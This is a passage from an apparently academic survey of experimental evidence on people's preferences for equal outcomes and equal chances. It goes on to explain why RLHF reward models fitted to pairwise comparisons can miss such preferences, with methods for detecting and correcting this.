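How much weight participants give to the total may also depend on who they are. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt reply in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that economics students choose a subject that teaches them in the first semester that efficiency is desirable, and that other people have a much weaker preference for efficiency. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a large and varied German sample in which half chose the equal division, 40 per cent the maximin division and only 10 per cent the largest total.

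### Sharing chances

Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures*, ran a laboratory experiment close to Diamond's case, in which only one of two people can have the good. They put 876 students in Heidelberg and Frankfurt into groups of three. In most groups, one student saw the political views of the other two and then decided which of them would get €8 and which €2. In the basic version, 28 deciders had one recipient whose views were closer to their own, and 25 of them gave that person the €8. But when deciders could set each recipient's chances instead, their most common choice was a fair lottery.

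Choosing a fair lottery is only weak evidence that someone values ex ante evenness, because a person who cares only about outcomes finds every lottery between (8, 2) and (2, 8) equally good and may pick even odds to break the tie. Paying for a lottery is better evidence. Most deciders left the decision to a public random draw when this was free, and a substantial share still did so when it cost them money. This evidence is not conclusive, because recipients could pay to reward or punish the decider, and some deciders may have used the draw to protect themselves.

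The fairness ratings are easier to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 7, deciders rated the fairness of the process at 2.45 when they had chosen the winner themselves and 4.03 when a random draw had. They rated the fairness of the resulting division low in both cases, at 2.43 and 2.84 respectively. They valued the fair chance but didn't think it made the result fair, which supports the view that people's preferences mix evenness of chances with evenness of outcomes.

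In another version, deciders could choose not to see the political views. When the recipients would not find out, 12.5 per cent declined the information, compared with 52.3 per cent when they would. A record that others can check, as in Broome's approach, may therefore matter more to some people than the chances themselves. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) find that people treat a fair procedure as distinct from a fair division, though linked to it. In their bargaining games, players accepted and rejected an unbiased random draw in much the same pattern as an even split. They also accepted a lopsided result more readily after an unbiased draw than after a biased one. Both findings support ex ante evenness, or a reward that counts the draw as part of the outcome.

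Kirsten and Ingrid Rohde compared five ways to pay ten people. The 55 students in Rotterdam who took part judged them as outsiders. In one version, each person received either 10 or 5 units:

| Option | Equal chances | Equal results | Students' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 units each | Yes | Yes | Joint first |
| A separate coin toss for each person | Yes | Rarely | Joint first |
| One coin toss for everybody | Yes | Yes | Level with these or just below |
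| 10 units for a random half | Yes | No | Fourth |
| 10 units for half, chosen by student number | No | No | Last |

The half-and-half Gini score of Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler puts four of these options in the same order, but it cannot explain the success of the separate tosses, whose results are nearly as uneven as those of the random half. The Rohdes' estimates suggest that the students disliked unequal expectations and, if anything, liked unequal results. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) find the same pattern in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, where students judged risks to other people's health. The evidence that these students liked unequal results was much weaker than the evidence that they disliked unequal expectations.

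Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl got a more divided result from 90 students in Maastricht, who split about €16 between two other people. The first recipient kept whatever the student assigned. The second faced a gamble whose average payout was the assigned amount. In the riskiest version, the second recipient received five times that amount with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Someone who wanted both recipients to have the same expected payout would always assign €8 to each. On average, the students assigned the second recipient €8.39 when there was no risk and €5.10 in the riskiest version.

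For 43 per cent of the students, the rule that best fitted their choices was to equalise expected payments, and for 7 per cent it was to equalise expected utilities. For another 14 per cent it was to minimise the gap in actual payments, and for 36 per cent it was to maximise the sum of expected utilities, with each further euro worth less than the one before. A reward with memory can express the last two rules, which together best fitted half the students, but not the first two.

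Some people follow neither kind of evenness consistently. In an experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues in San Diego, students assigned lottery tickets to two poor Kenyan households, one of which would win $10. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the student assigned ten more. If the computer had given household A six tickets, for example, the student could equalise the chances by giving A four. More than 60 per cent of choices equalised the chances. Some students then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, which in this example left A with a 40 per cent chance. They tended to switch to giving each household five.

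Under Epstein and Segal's updating rule, the students would keep the original plan, since A had already had the better chance in the computer's half of the draw. The switch was deliberate, because students who could plan for each case in advance tended to plan it. Someone who cares only about results would be indifferent throughout, but further tests indicated a strict preference. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people apply a simple rule of equality to whatever choice they currently face. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that changing one's mind after relevant news could also be rational.

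People's past choices also matter. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues let outside judges redistribute money after others had chosen between safe and risky options. The judges evened out the money between a lucky and an unlucky gambler, but did not compensate an unlucky gambler with money from someone who had played safe. In a later experiment by Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, one worker had $6 and another nothing. When the difference was due to luck, about 80 per cent of Norwegian judges and 55 per cent of American ones split the money equally. When it was due to productivity, only 35 per cent of the Norwegians did. No function of people's totals can fit these judgements, but a reward with memory can if the run records what each person chose and did.

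### Health

Health economists ask similar questions about medical treatment. The *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool*, based on a Dutch survey from June 2025, reports that 89 per cent of respondents would accept a smaller total gain in health to favour the worse-off. The median Atkinson inequality aversion was 5.36. Both figures come from the 472 of 1,101 respondents who remained after checks on whether people understood the task.

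An inequality aversion of 5.36 meant that a gain for the worse-off fifth counted only 2.6 times as much as one for the better-off fifth, which implies that the two groups' health differed by about 20 per cent. For monthly incomes of €800 and €3,300, the same parameter would make a euro for the poorer person worth about 2,000 times as much. An agent that distributes money should therefore not use a parameter estimated from a survey about health. The amount of inequality people accept also depends on what is being distributed. Macchia and Ariely (2021) asked more than 5,000 Americans about several domains and found that they accept more inequality in wealth than in education or health.

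Most of these answers support a concave function of each person's health, which is nonlinear in totals, but results from other surveys differ on its shape. *Inequality Aversion in Health*, with 946 responses from Norway, finds a median aversion of 3.52. Respondents' answers were inconsistent when the initial inequality changed, so Atkinson's family may not fit them with any single parameter. In another Norwegian study, *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off*, 468 respondents considered the size of an improvement but not how ill the patient was beforehand, which supports the linear reading. In China, *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* finds that people would spread small gains over many patients but concentrate gains above about 4.6 years of life on a few. That preference violates the transfer principle for large gains, but a reward with memory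 could still express it with a function that is concave at first and then convex.

In *The Citizens' Distributional Preferences for Health Care Resource Allocations*, Hansen, Kjær and Gyrd-Hansen (2025) randomly assigned people to one of two perspectives. One group acted as social decision makers for current patients (ex post). The other chose as if buying insurance for themselves, with an equal chance of ending up in each future position (ex ante). The ex ante group gave less support to maximising health and, according to passages quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value*, more to equality. Hansen and colleagues attribute the difference to option value, the value of knowing that treatment will be available even if one never needs it.

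A self-interested person who satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom can insure against bad luck, so this result is not evidence that people want others to have equal expectations. Everyone with secure access also receives option value in every run, so a designer can count it in people's totals. The result is a reason to measure benefits more broadly, but it does not settle whether a reward can express the preference.

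### How much depends on the question

Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked a representative sample of Finns two questions about inequality. One proposed taxing high earners to help low earners, with part of the money lost in the transfer. A respondent with an inequality aversion of 1 would accept if about a quarter of the money arrived, and one with an aversion of 0.5 would accept if about half did. Most respondents refused even when about half would arrive, which implies an aversion below 0.5. The other question asked them to choose between two wage distributions, one more equal and one with a higher average, and the answers implied a median aversion above 3. The same population appeared nearly indifferent to inequality or strongly averse to it, depending on how they were asked. In the tax question, respondents may have been defending the status quo, or may have thought that high earners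 deserved their pay.

People also choose differently as participants and as judges. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch gave each of 167 students in Mannheim 12 units, from which they could transfer some to another person at a loss. On average, they gave up 1.6 units when they knew which position was theirs and 3.5 when they might end up in either position. But when nobody else was involved and the transfer went from their own good outcome to their own bad one, they still gave up 3.1. Most of the apparent fairness of students who didn't know their position could therefore be caution about their own pay. A designer who wants to know how an agent should treat other people learns more from outside judges, whose own pay isn't at stake.

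The stakes in the laboratory are small, too. The students in Andreoni and Miller's study earned between $10 and $20 on average. Ten dollars hardly changes how even two people's lifetime totals are, so someone concerned with those totals would have almost no reason to split it equally. People who do split it equally are presumably judging the experiment by itself. These experiments do not test whether they would want a hospital's agent to even out its effects over each week, each illness or each life.

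### Errors to correct or values to respect

When someone's answer violates an axiom, a designer can treat the answer as a mistake or build the agent to respect it. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare*, argues that welfare functions should express the varied preferences people actually have, and warns that economists sometimes pick a function to justify a policy they already favour. Manski says many moral philosophers instead argue for principles whether or not members of society agree. Schokkaert and Tarroux deny that a majority can settle an ethical question, but they want theorists to answer the majority's objections.

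The case that people reject the transfer principle because of a genuine value, rather than by accident, is fairly strong. If students had rejected it by accident, stating it in words should have raised agreement, but agreement fell and few changed their earlier answers. The rejections also follow a pattern, since people object mainly to transfers that isolate the poorest. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, suggest that the modern form of the principle may be inappropriate. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) gives a reason why, which is that narrowing the gap between two people need not make the whole distribution more equal. A defender of the principle can reply that the verbal question was abstract and hard to follow.

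Some violations of monotonicity should be handled in the measure of benefit rather than in the welfare function. If a rich person's gain makes the poor feel poorer, a respondent can reject monotonicity in income but accept it in well-being. But when Matthew Weinzierl described such a loss of well-being to American respondents, about half did not accept it as a reason for compensation. A designer who includes envy in the totals would be overruling those respondents.

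Other answers change when people learn more. Richard Cookson, Matthew Robson and colleagues showed a small group the consequences of their choices and a video of arguments on both sides, and the group became less averse to health inequality. A judgement that people keep after learning more deserves more respect than a first reaction. Schokkaert and Tarroux recommend giving people this kind of chance to reconsider, but caution that new information can also steer those who had no firm opinion.

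The question matters most for independence, because a reward with memory is enough only if people's preferences satisfy that axiom. In a study by Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert, only 10 to 13 per cent of students obeyed the axioms of expected utility when they compared the pay at two firms. Lapses are common in complicated choices, and most of them probably have nothing to do with fair chances, so the result may not mean that no reward fits most people. A strict preference for a fair draw differs from a lapse because people can explain it and will sometimes pay for the draw.

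Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that no one has yet directly tested the principles at stake. An experimenter could offer people a choice between a coin toss that gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) and a guaranteed (4.4, 0), explain that the guaranteed option gives a better distribution however the coin lands, and see who still chooses the toss.

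## Learning a preference for evenness from human feedback

Experiments give a designer a rough idea of how much people care about evenness, but an agent needs an objective it can optimise. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* notes that work on fair reinforcement learning usually assumes the designer knows the preference in advance. The common alternative is to show people pairs of runs, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to the answers. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward has the wrong form, it can fail to capture even a clear preference for evenness.

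### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R(h)$ is the score of run $h$, a judge prefers $h$ to another run $h'$ with probability

$$P(h\succ h')=\frac{e^{R(h)}}{e^{R(h)}+e^{R(h')}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(h)-R(h'))}}.$$

A lead of 1 means the judge prefers $h$ 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. The designer looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable by minimising a loss, the average of $-\ln P$ over all the answers.

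In the version that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, $R(h)$ is the sum of the rewards at each step. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward can express the task, because the reward model takes one transition at a time and returns one number.

### How the wish for evenness disappears

Suppose an agent helps either Ann or Bob at each of two steps, and a judge scores runs by the worse-off person's total. Ann–Bob and Bob–Ann score 1, while Ann–Ann and Bob–Bob score 0. Let $x$ be the extra reward for helping Ann instead of Bob at the first step, and $y$ the extra reward at the second, so that the reward may depend on the time. Relative to Bob–Bob, the runs then earn:

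| Run | Judge's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann–Ann | 0 | $x+y$ |
| Ann–Bob | 1 | $x$ |
| Bob–Ann | 1 | $y$ |
| Bob–Bob | 0 | 0 |

To rank Ann–Bob above Bob–Bob, the reward needs a positive $x$. To rank Bob–Ann above Ann–Ann, it needs a negative one.

Fitting software still returns an answer. If the judge compares each even run with each uneven run equally often and always chooses the even one, the average loss is

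$$\tfrac14\left[\ln(1+e^{-x})+\ln(1+e^{x})+\ln(1+e^{-y})+\ln(1+e^{y})\right].$$

Its minimum is at $x=y=0$, where all four runs have the same score, so the fitted reward ranks no run above another even though the judge's answers were always consistent. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around this estimate.

On these four runs alone, a designer might notice that the model predicts no better than chance. The failure is easier to miss in a realistic dataset, where high overall accuracy can hide it. If nine in ten comparisons are between runs that differ in the total amount of help, and the model gets all of those right and half of the rest, it agrees with the judge 95 per cent of the time.

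Unbalanced data can make the reward actively harmful. Suppose the agent has mostly been helping Bob, so the judge sees Bob–Bob three times as often as Ann–Ann. The best fit is $x=y=\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Ann–Ann scores 2.20, the two even runs 1.10 and Bob–Bob 0, so the model ranks helping only Ann above helping both. It agrees with 75 per cent of the judge's answers, so it could easily be mistaken for a good model of a careless judge. An agent that maximises this reward will help only Ann, and the next batch of comparisons will push the reward towards Bob. The temporary rewards in convex reinforcement learning swing in the same way, but that method averages the agent's policies, whereas this one keeps only the latest.

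A reward that depends on the running totals avoids all this, because it can match the judge's scores exactly.

### Signs of a lost preference

No per-step reward can reproduce the judge's answers, because replacing Ann with Bob at the second step improves a run that began with Ann and worsens one that began with Bob. Changing one step at a time gives a cycle from Ann–Ann to Ann–Bob, Bob–Bob, Bob–Ann and back to Ann–Ann. The judge rates these changes good, bad, good and bad, while the fitted model predicts no difference, so the model's errors alternate in sign around the cycle. More data would average out random mistakes by the judge, but it would not remove this pattern.

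A designer can measure it with the quantity

$$D=R(\text{Ann–Bob})+R(\text{Bob–Ann})-R(\text{Ann–Ann})-R(\text{Bob–Bob}),$$

which is zero for every sum of step rewards. If the judge prefers Ann–Bob to Ann–Ann in 80 per cent of repeated trials, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference in score at $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With the same figure for Bob–Ann against Bob–Bob, $D$ is 2.77.

No score for runs, with or without memory, can fit answers that form a cycle, such as preferring a first run to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Pooled answers from several people can form such a cycle even when each person's answers are consistent.

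Another sign is that the fitted weights change with the starting totals. If Ann starts with 2 units and Bob with none, the judge's scores are 2 for Bob–Bob, 1 for the mixed runs and 0 for Ann–Ann. A reward of 1 for helping Bob fits these scores perfectly. If Bob starts with the 2 units instead, the reward that fits is 1 for helping Ann. A designer who collects data from only one starting point may see an excellent fit and mistakenly conclude that the judge favours one person over the other.

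A more general check comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. For a reward per step, the running totals are hidden context. Their method fits a whole distribution of possible scores to each option $a$, with mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$, and then calculates

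$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]},$$

the share of the variation that the visible features explain. They tested it on chatbot responses that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels. A low value indicates that something is missing, though the designer still has to find out what.

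### What each kind of feedback can identify

Some questions cannot reveal a preference for evenness however many people answer them.

| Feedback | What it can determine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single steps, without the totals | A Markov reward | Evenness over the run |
| Comparisons of whole runs, answered without error | The order of the runs | How much better one run is than another |
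| Comparisons of whole runs, with errors that follow Bradley and Terry | A memory reward, up to an added constant | The value of fair chances |
| Comparisons of lotteries or policies | The value of fair chances as well | Little in principle, but the questions are harder to answer |

Knowing the order of single runs is not enough to rank policies that involve chance. Suppose ten units are divided between Ann and Bob, and each division is scored by either the smaller of their two totals or the sum of the totals' square roots. Both scores fall as the division moves away from (5, 5), so they put all possible divisions in the same order, and a judge who never makes a mistake would answer every question about single runs identically under either rule. But the two rules give different rankings of (8, 2) for certain and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (5, 5). The toss is better by the smaller total,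 at an average of 2.5 against 2, while the certain division is better by the square roots, at 4.24 against an average of 3.82.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers how strongly a judge prefers one run to another from how consistently the judge chooses it. The more often the judge picks the same run from a pair, the further apart the two scores will be. This assumes that inconsistent choices reflect a weak preference. If a judge wavers because some runs are long and hard to follow, the formula will treat confusion as near-indifference.

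A preference for fair chances is even harder to learn. Someone who values a single coin toss at the start and someone who doesn't can agree on how to rank every pair of runs, including that (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good and that (5, 5) is better. To tell them apart, the designer has to ask about the coin toss itself, or about policies along with the probabilities of their results.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, argue that preferences between lotteries over endless runs can't be elicited in practice, because such lotteries contain too much information for a person to process. They prove that comparisons of short pieces of runs can be enough. But they assume, as their first axiom, that some reward for the latest state and action already expresses the person's preferences over lotteries. A wish for even expected totals violates this axiom, so the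 theorem doesn't cover it. Their practical objection is also weaker for evenness, because a lottery over two people's totals fits in one sentence, and the experiments with students routinely asked about such lotteries.

Their paper raises a separate problem with showing people only part of a run. A judge who sees Ann receive help twice may not mind, expecting Bob's turn to come next. Marklund and Van Roy model this by adding the judge's estimate $V(s_T)$ of what will follow the last visible state $s_T$ to the rewards in the piece:

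$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

Fitting $r$ and $V$ together separates what judges want from what they expect, even when their expectations are wrong. For evenness, it is simpler to show judges whole runs. When that isn't possible, the designer can at least tell them what each person had before the piece began and what will happen afterwards.

### Learning the welfare function

A designer who can measure each person's total only needs to learn how the judge combines the totals, not an arbitrary memory reward. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* for weighted power means, which generalize Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent by replacing $1-\varepsilon$ with any number $p$ and allowing people to have different weights. The data can be either the judge's scores for lists of utilities or comparisons between two lists.

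If the designer knows the weights, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people $d$. This is because the preferred list in any pair can switch only a limited number of times as $p$ varies, so a set of answers divides the possible values of $p$ into relatively few intervals. If the weights are unknown, the number of comparisons grows like $d\log d$. The guarantee is still loose. For 18 people with known weights and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the excess error rate falls below 1 only after roughly 28,000 comparisons.

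The experiments used utilities from earlier research on an American non-profit that distributes donated food. That research had estimated how 18 of the organisation's stakeholders would value sending a donation to each of hundreds of recipient organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a welfare function, used it to generate noisy answers, and checked whether their algorithm could recover it. The algorithm tries many values of $p$ and adjusts the weights for each. With more data and less noise, the estimated weights approached the true ones.

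The estimate of $p$ was less stable in a test at $p=-1.62$, an inequality aversion of 2.62, than in one at $p=1.62$, where the function favours uneven lists. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing $p$ affects the loss less when $p$ is negative. This is a drawback for a designer interested in evenness, because the answers are least informative about the exact strength of inequality aversion when that aversion is strong. The method also cannot learn functions outside its chosen family, such as the Gini.

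A survey can measure the same parameter more directly. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks respondents how valuable it would be for society to give an extra unit of utility to someone at each of seven starting levels, from 3 to 9. In Atkinson's family, a respondent who thinks the unit is worth twice as much at level 4 as at level 8 has an aversion $\varepsilon$ of 1. With seven levels, the designer can also check whether any single $\varepsilon$ fits the answers.

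Sometimes nobody has measured the totals either. *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each person or objective from comparisons of short pieces of runs. The model adds up each person's learned rewards over a piece, applies a generalised Gini function to the totals, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the function acts on totals, it can represent the judge who prefers Ann–Bob to Ann–Ann. The designer fixes the Gini weights in advance, each half the one before, so the method learns what benefits each person but not how much the judge cares about evenness.

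The fitted model assumes that the judge cares about evenness within each piece, but the agent is trained to maximise the Gini function of people's expected totals. An agent that tosses one coin and helps the winner for the whole run does perfectly on the training objective, even if the judge would dislike every run. The tests do not show whether the trained agent behaved this way, because the reported welfare scores come from totals averaged over 100 runs.

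The tests covered the conservation of two species, a grid with three resources, and a traffic junction with four roads. In all three, the method had a higher Gini score and less variation between objectives than an agent trained on the true rewards and one trained on a single learned reward, though total waiting time at the junction was slightly longer. The preferences came from a program rather than people. The later journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds simulated judges who are short-sighted, deviate from their own standards or give corrupted answers, and reports that the method still balances efficiency and equity. *Preference-based Multi-Objective* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a related paper without a fairness goal, proves that comparisons can lead to policies across the whole Pareto frontier,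 the set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective.

### Why a language-model reward misses evenness across users

When developers train a language model, the reward model usually scores a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

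where the second term penalises moving too far from the earlier model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reward for the whole response is a memory reward for everything inside it. If a user asks for a rota of household chores, the reward model receives the complete rota and can score five chores each above nine and one.

Rewards are only averaged across responses, so an assistant that gives one user an answer of quality 9 and another an answer of quality 1 does as well as one that gives both a 5. Applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the quality of each response would help if each user sent exactly one prompt, since the uneven assistant would then average 2 and the even one 2.24. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a welfare function of this type for the users of a generative AI tool and applies it ex post, to realised outcomes.

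Summing the square roots of conversation scores fails to capture evenness between users when users return. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two conversations, and two of the four go well (scoring 9) and two go badly (scoring 1). The sum of square roots is 8 whether each of them has one good conversation or Ann has both. To distinguish these cases, the reward must use a record of how well the assistant served each user before. Maximin and the Gini require even more information, because they make the value of one user's answer depend on how everyone else is doing.

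Preference data also usually lack the information needed to compare users. People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This doesn't matter when the goal is to maximize the average score, because every policy's average changes by the same amount. But judging evenness across users requires knowing whose score is low, which depends on $c(x)$. A designer therefore needs ratings on a common scale or a measured outcome, such as whether each user solved the problem.

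### Fairness between judges

Much of the research on fairness in RLHF is about how to combine the opinions of people who disagree, which is a separate problem from evenness. Ten judges may all want Ann and Bob to receive the same amount, and a per-step reward still fails to capture that preference even though there is no disagreement to settle. Judges can also disagree about something unrelated to evenness, such as whether a chatbot should make jokes, and then the problem is deciding whose taste counts. The two problems overlap when the judges are also the users and their preferences measure how well the system serves them.

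Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people disagree, ordinary fitting ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, on average. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications, and most of its users have high incomes. Mentioning a grant for low-income students slightly annoys the majority and greatly helps the rest. If 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of utility from the mention and 20 per cent each gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But four in five comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons of this kind.

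Maximin training is designed to protect the minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits several reward models at once. Its algorithm assigns each judge to the model that best explains their answers, refits each model to its own judges, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group of judges is currently worst off.

In their larger experiment, GPT-4 played judges from two groups with different tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority judges rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy for the majority rose from 67 to 72 per cent. When a language model was trained at the 10:1 ratio, the minority preferred it to the original in only 45 or 46 per cent of comparisons on each of three datasets. Maximin training raised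 this to between 56 and 60 per cent, with no loss to the majority. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority's result improved by about 10 points or more on every dataset.

The objective takes the minimum of expected rewards, so it is an ex ante goal across groups, and averaging within each group ignores unevenness among its members. It also assumes that rewards can be compared between groups. Preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, and adding 5 to one group's reward can change which group counts as worst off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead aims to give each group welfare comparable to the best it could have had from any fixed lottery over responses. This guarantee holds for overlapping groups and doesn't require determining which group is worse off,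 but for the same reason it doesn't ensure evenness. If one group could get at most 10 and another at most 2, rewards of 5 and 1 would give each group half of its best but would still be unequal.

Other recent work distributes influence or attention. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for alignment with each group in proportion to its share of the population, and *MPO* (2025) mixes policies for different preferences after training, partly because maximin training has practical limitations. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) decides whose feedback to collect next by applying a welfare function to how well the data represent each type of person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person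 chosen at random, so everyone has an equal chance of getting their way but only one person does.

Comparisons between two responses may also fail to show how divided people are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the judges and 1 to the rest. Votes between them split evenly. If a third response is also worth 3 to one half and 1 to the other, every pair still splits evenly, whether the third response pleases the same half as the second or the opposite half. But when people choose the best of all three, half of them pick the first response if the other two please the same half, and nobody picks it if they please opposite halves. The paper reports a proof that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three questions identify essentially everything a welfare function needs. Response times can also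 indicate how strong a preference is.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each judge ranks responses by a weighted sum of their features, and that the fitted reward is also a weighted sum. It proves that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for convex losses in general, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every judge prefers the second. Any one judge's weights would give a reward that respects this shared preference, but the fitting procedure can produce different weights. The fitted reward also fails to match the answers of the judge of Ann and Bob, but for a simpler reason, because no reward per step could match them.

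Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, find that the problem persists with more flexible rewards, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Because the fit balances all the comparisons at once, frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses can outweigh a unanimous preference about a rare or subtle difference. For weighted sums, they restore respect for unanimity in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions of difference equally and all differences have the same size. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the algorithm, which then violates unanimity and majority opinion less often than the standard fit on artificial and real data.

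The practical lesson of Hollender and Kraiczy's result for learning evenness is to design the set of comparisons rather than use whatever the current agent produces. But a balanced set cannot fix a reward that lacks the running totals. Even if the questions about Ann and Bob are perfectly balanced, a reward fitted without those totals gives the two options equal scores.

### What to ask, fit and check

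These results suggest the following procedure for two people, which extends to more.

1. Decide whose totals matter, in what quantity and over what period. Choose judges who have no stake in the result, and show them everyone's totals at the start and end of each run.
2. Pick pairs of steps and ask about all four ways of dividing them between Ann and Bob, equally often. Repeat some questions to measure errors, and repeat the whole set from several starting totals.
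3. Ask for trade-offs without chance. A judge who prefers (9, 1) to 2.5 each, but 3.5 each to (9, 1), has an aversion between about 0.74 and 1.31 in Atkinson's family.
4. Ask which certain equal amount is as good as a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). For someone who averages ex ante and ex post Gini scores, the answer is $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on fair chances. Then ask the same about a toss between (4, 4) and (0, 0). If that answer is below 2, the judge dislikes risk in general, and the first answer understates the value of fair chances.
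5. Fit three models to the answers: fixed weights for each person, a welfare function of each run's totals, and a mixture that adds a welfare function of expected totals. Prefer the simplest one that predicts new answers about as well as the others. The first leads to a Markov reward, the second to a memory reward, and the third to an objective that the agent must optimise directly.
6. Report accuracy separately for questions in which only the distribution differs. Calculate $D$, compare the fitted weights across starting totals, and look for cycles in each judge's answers.
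7. Train the agent, save several policies along the way, and ask the judges to rank them. Show typical runs from each policy together with each person's average over many runs, since a policy can look even in one view and uneven in the other. If the judges' ranking differs from the model's, add these comparisons to the data and fit again.
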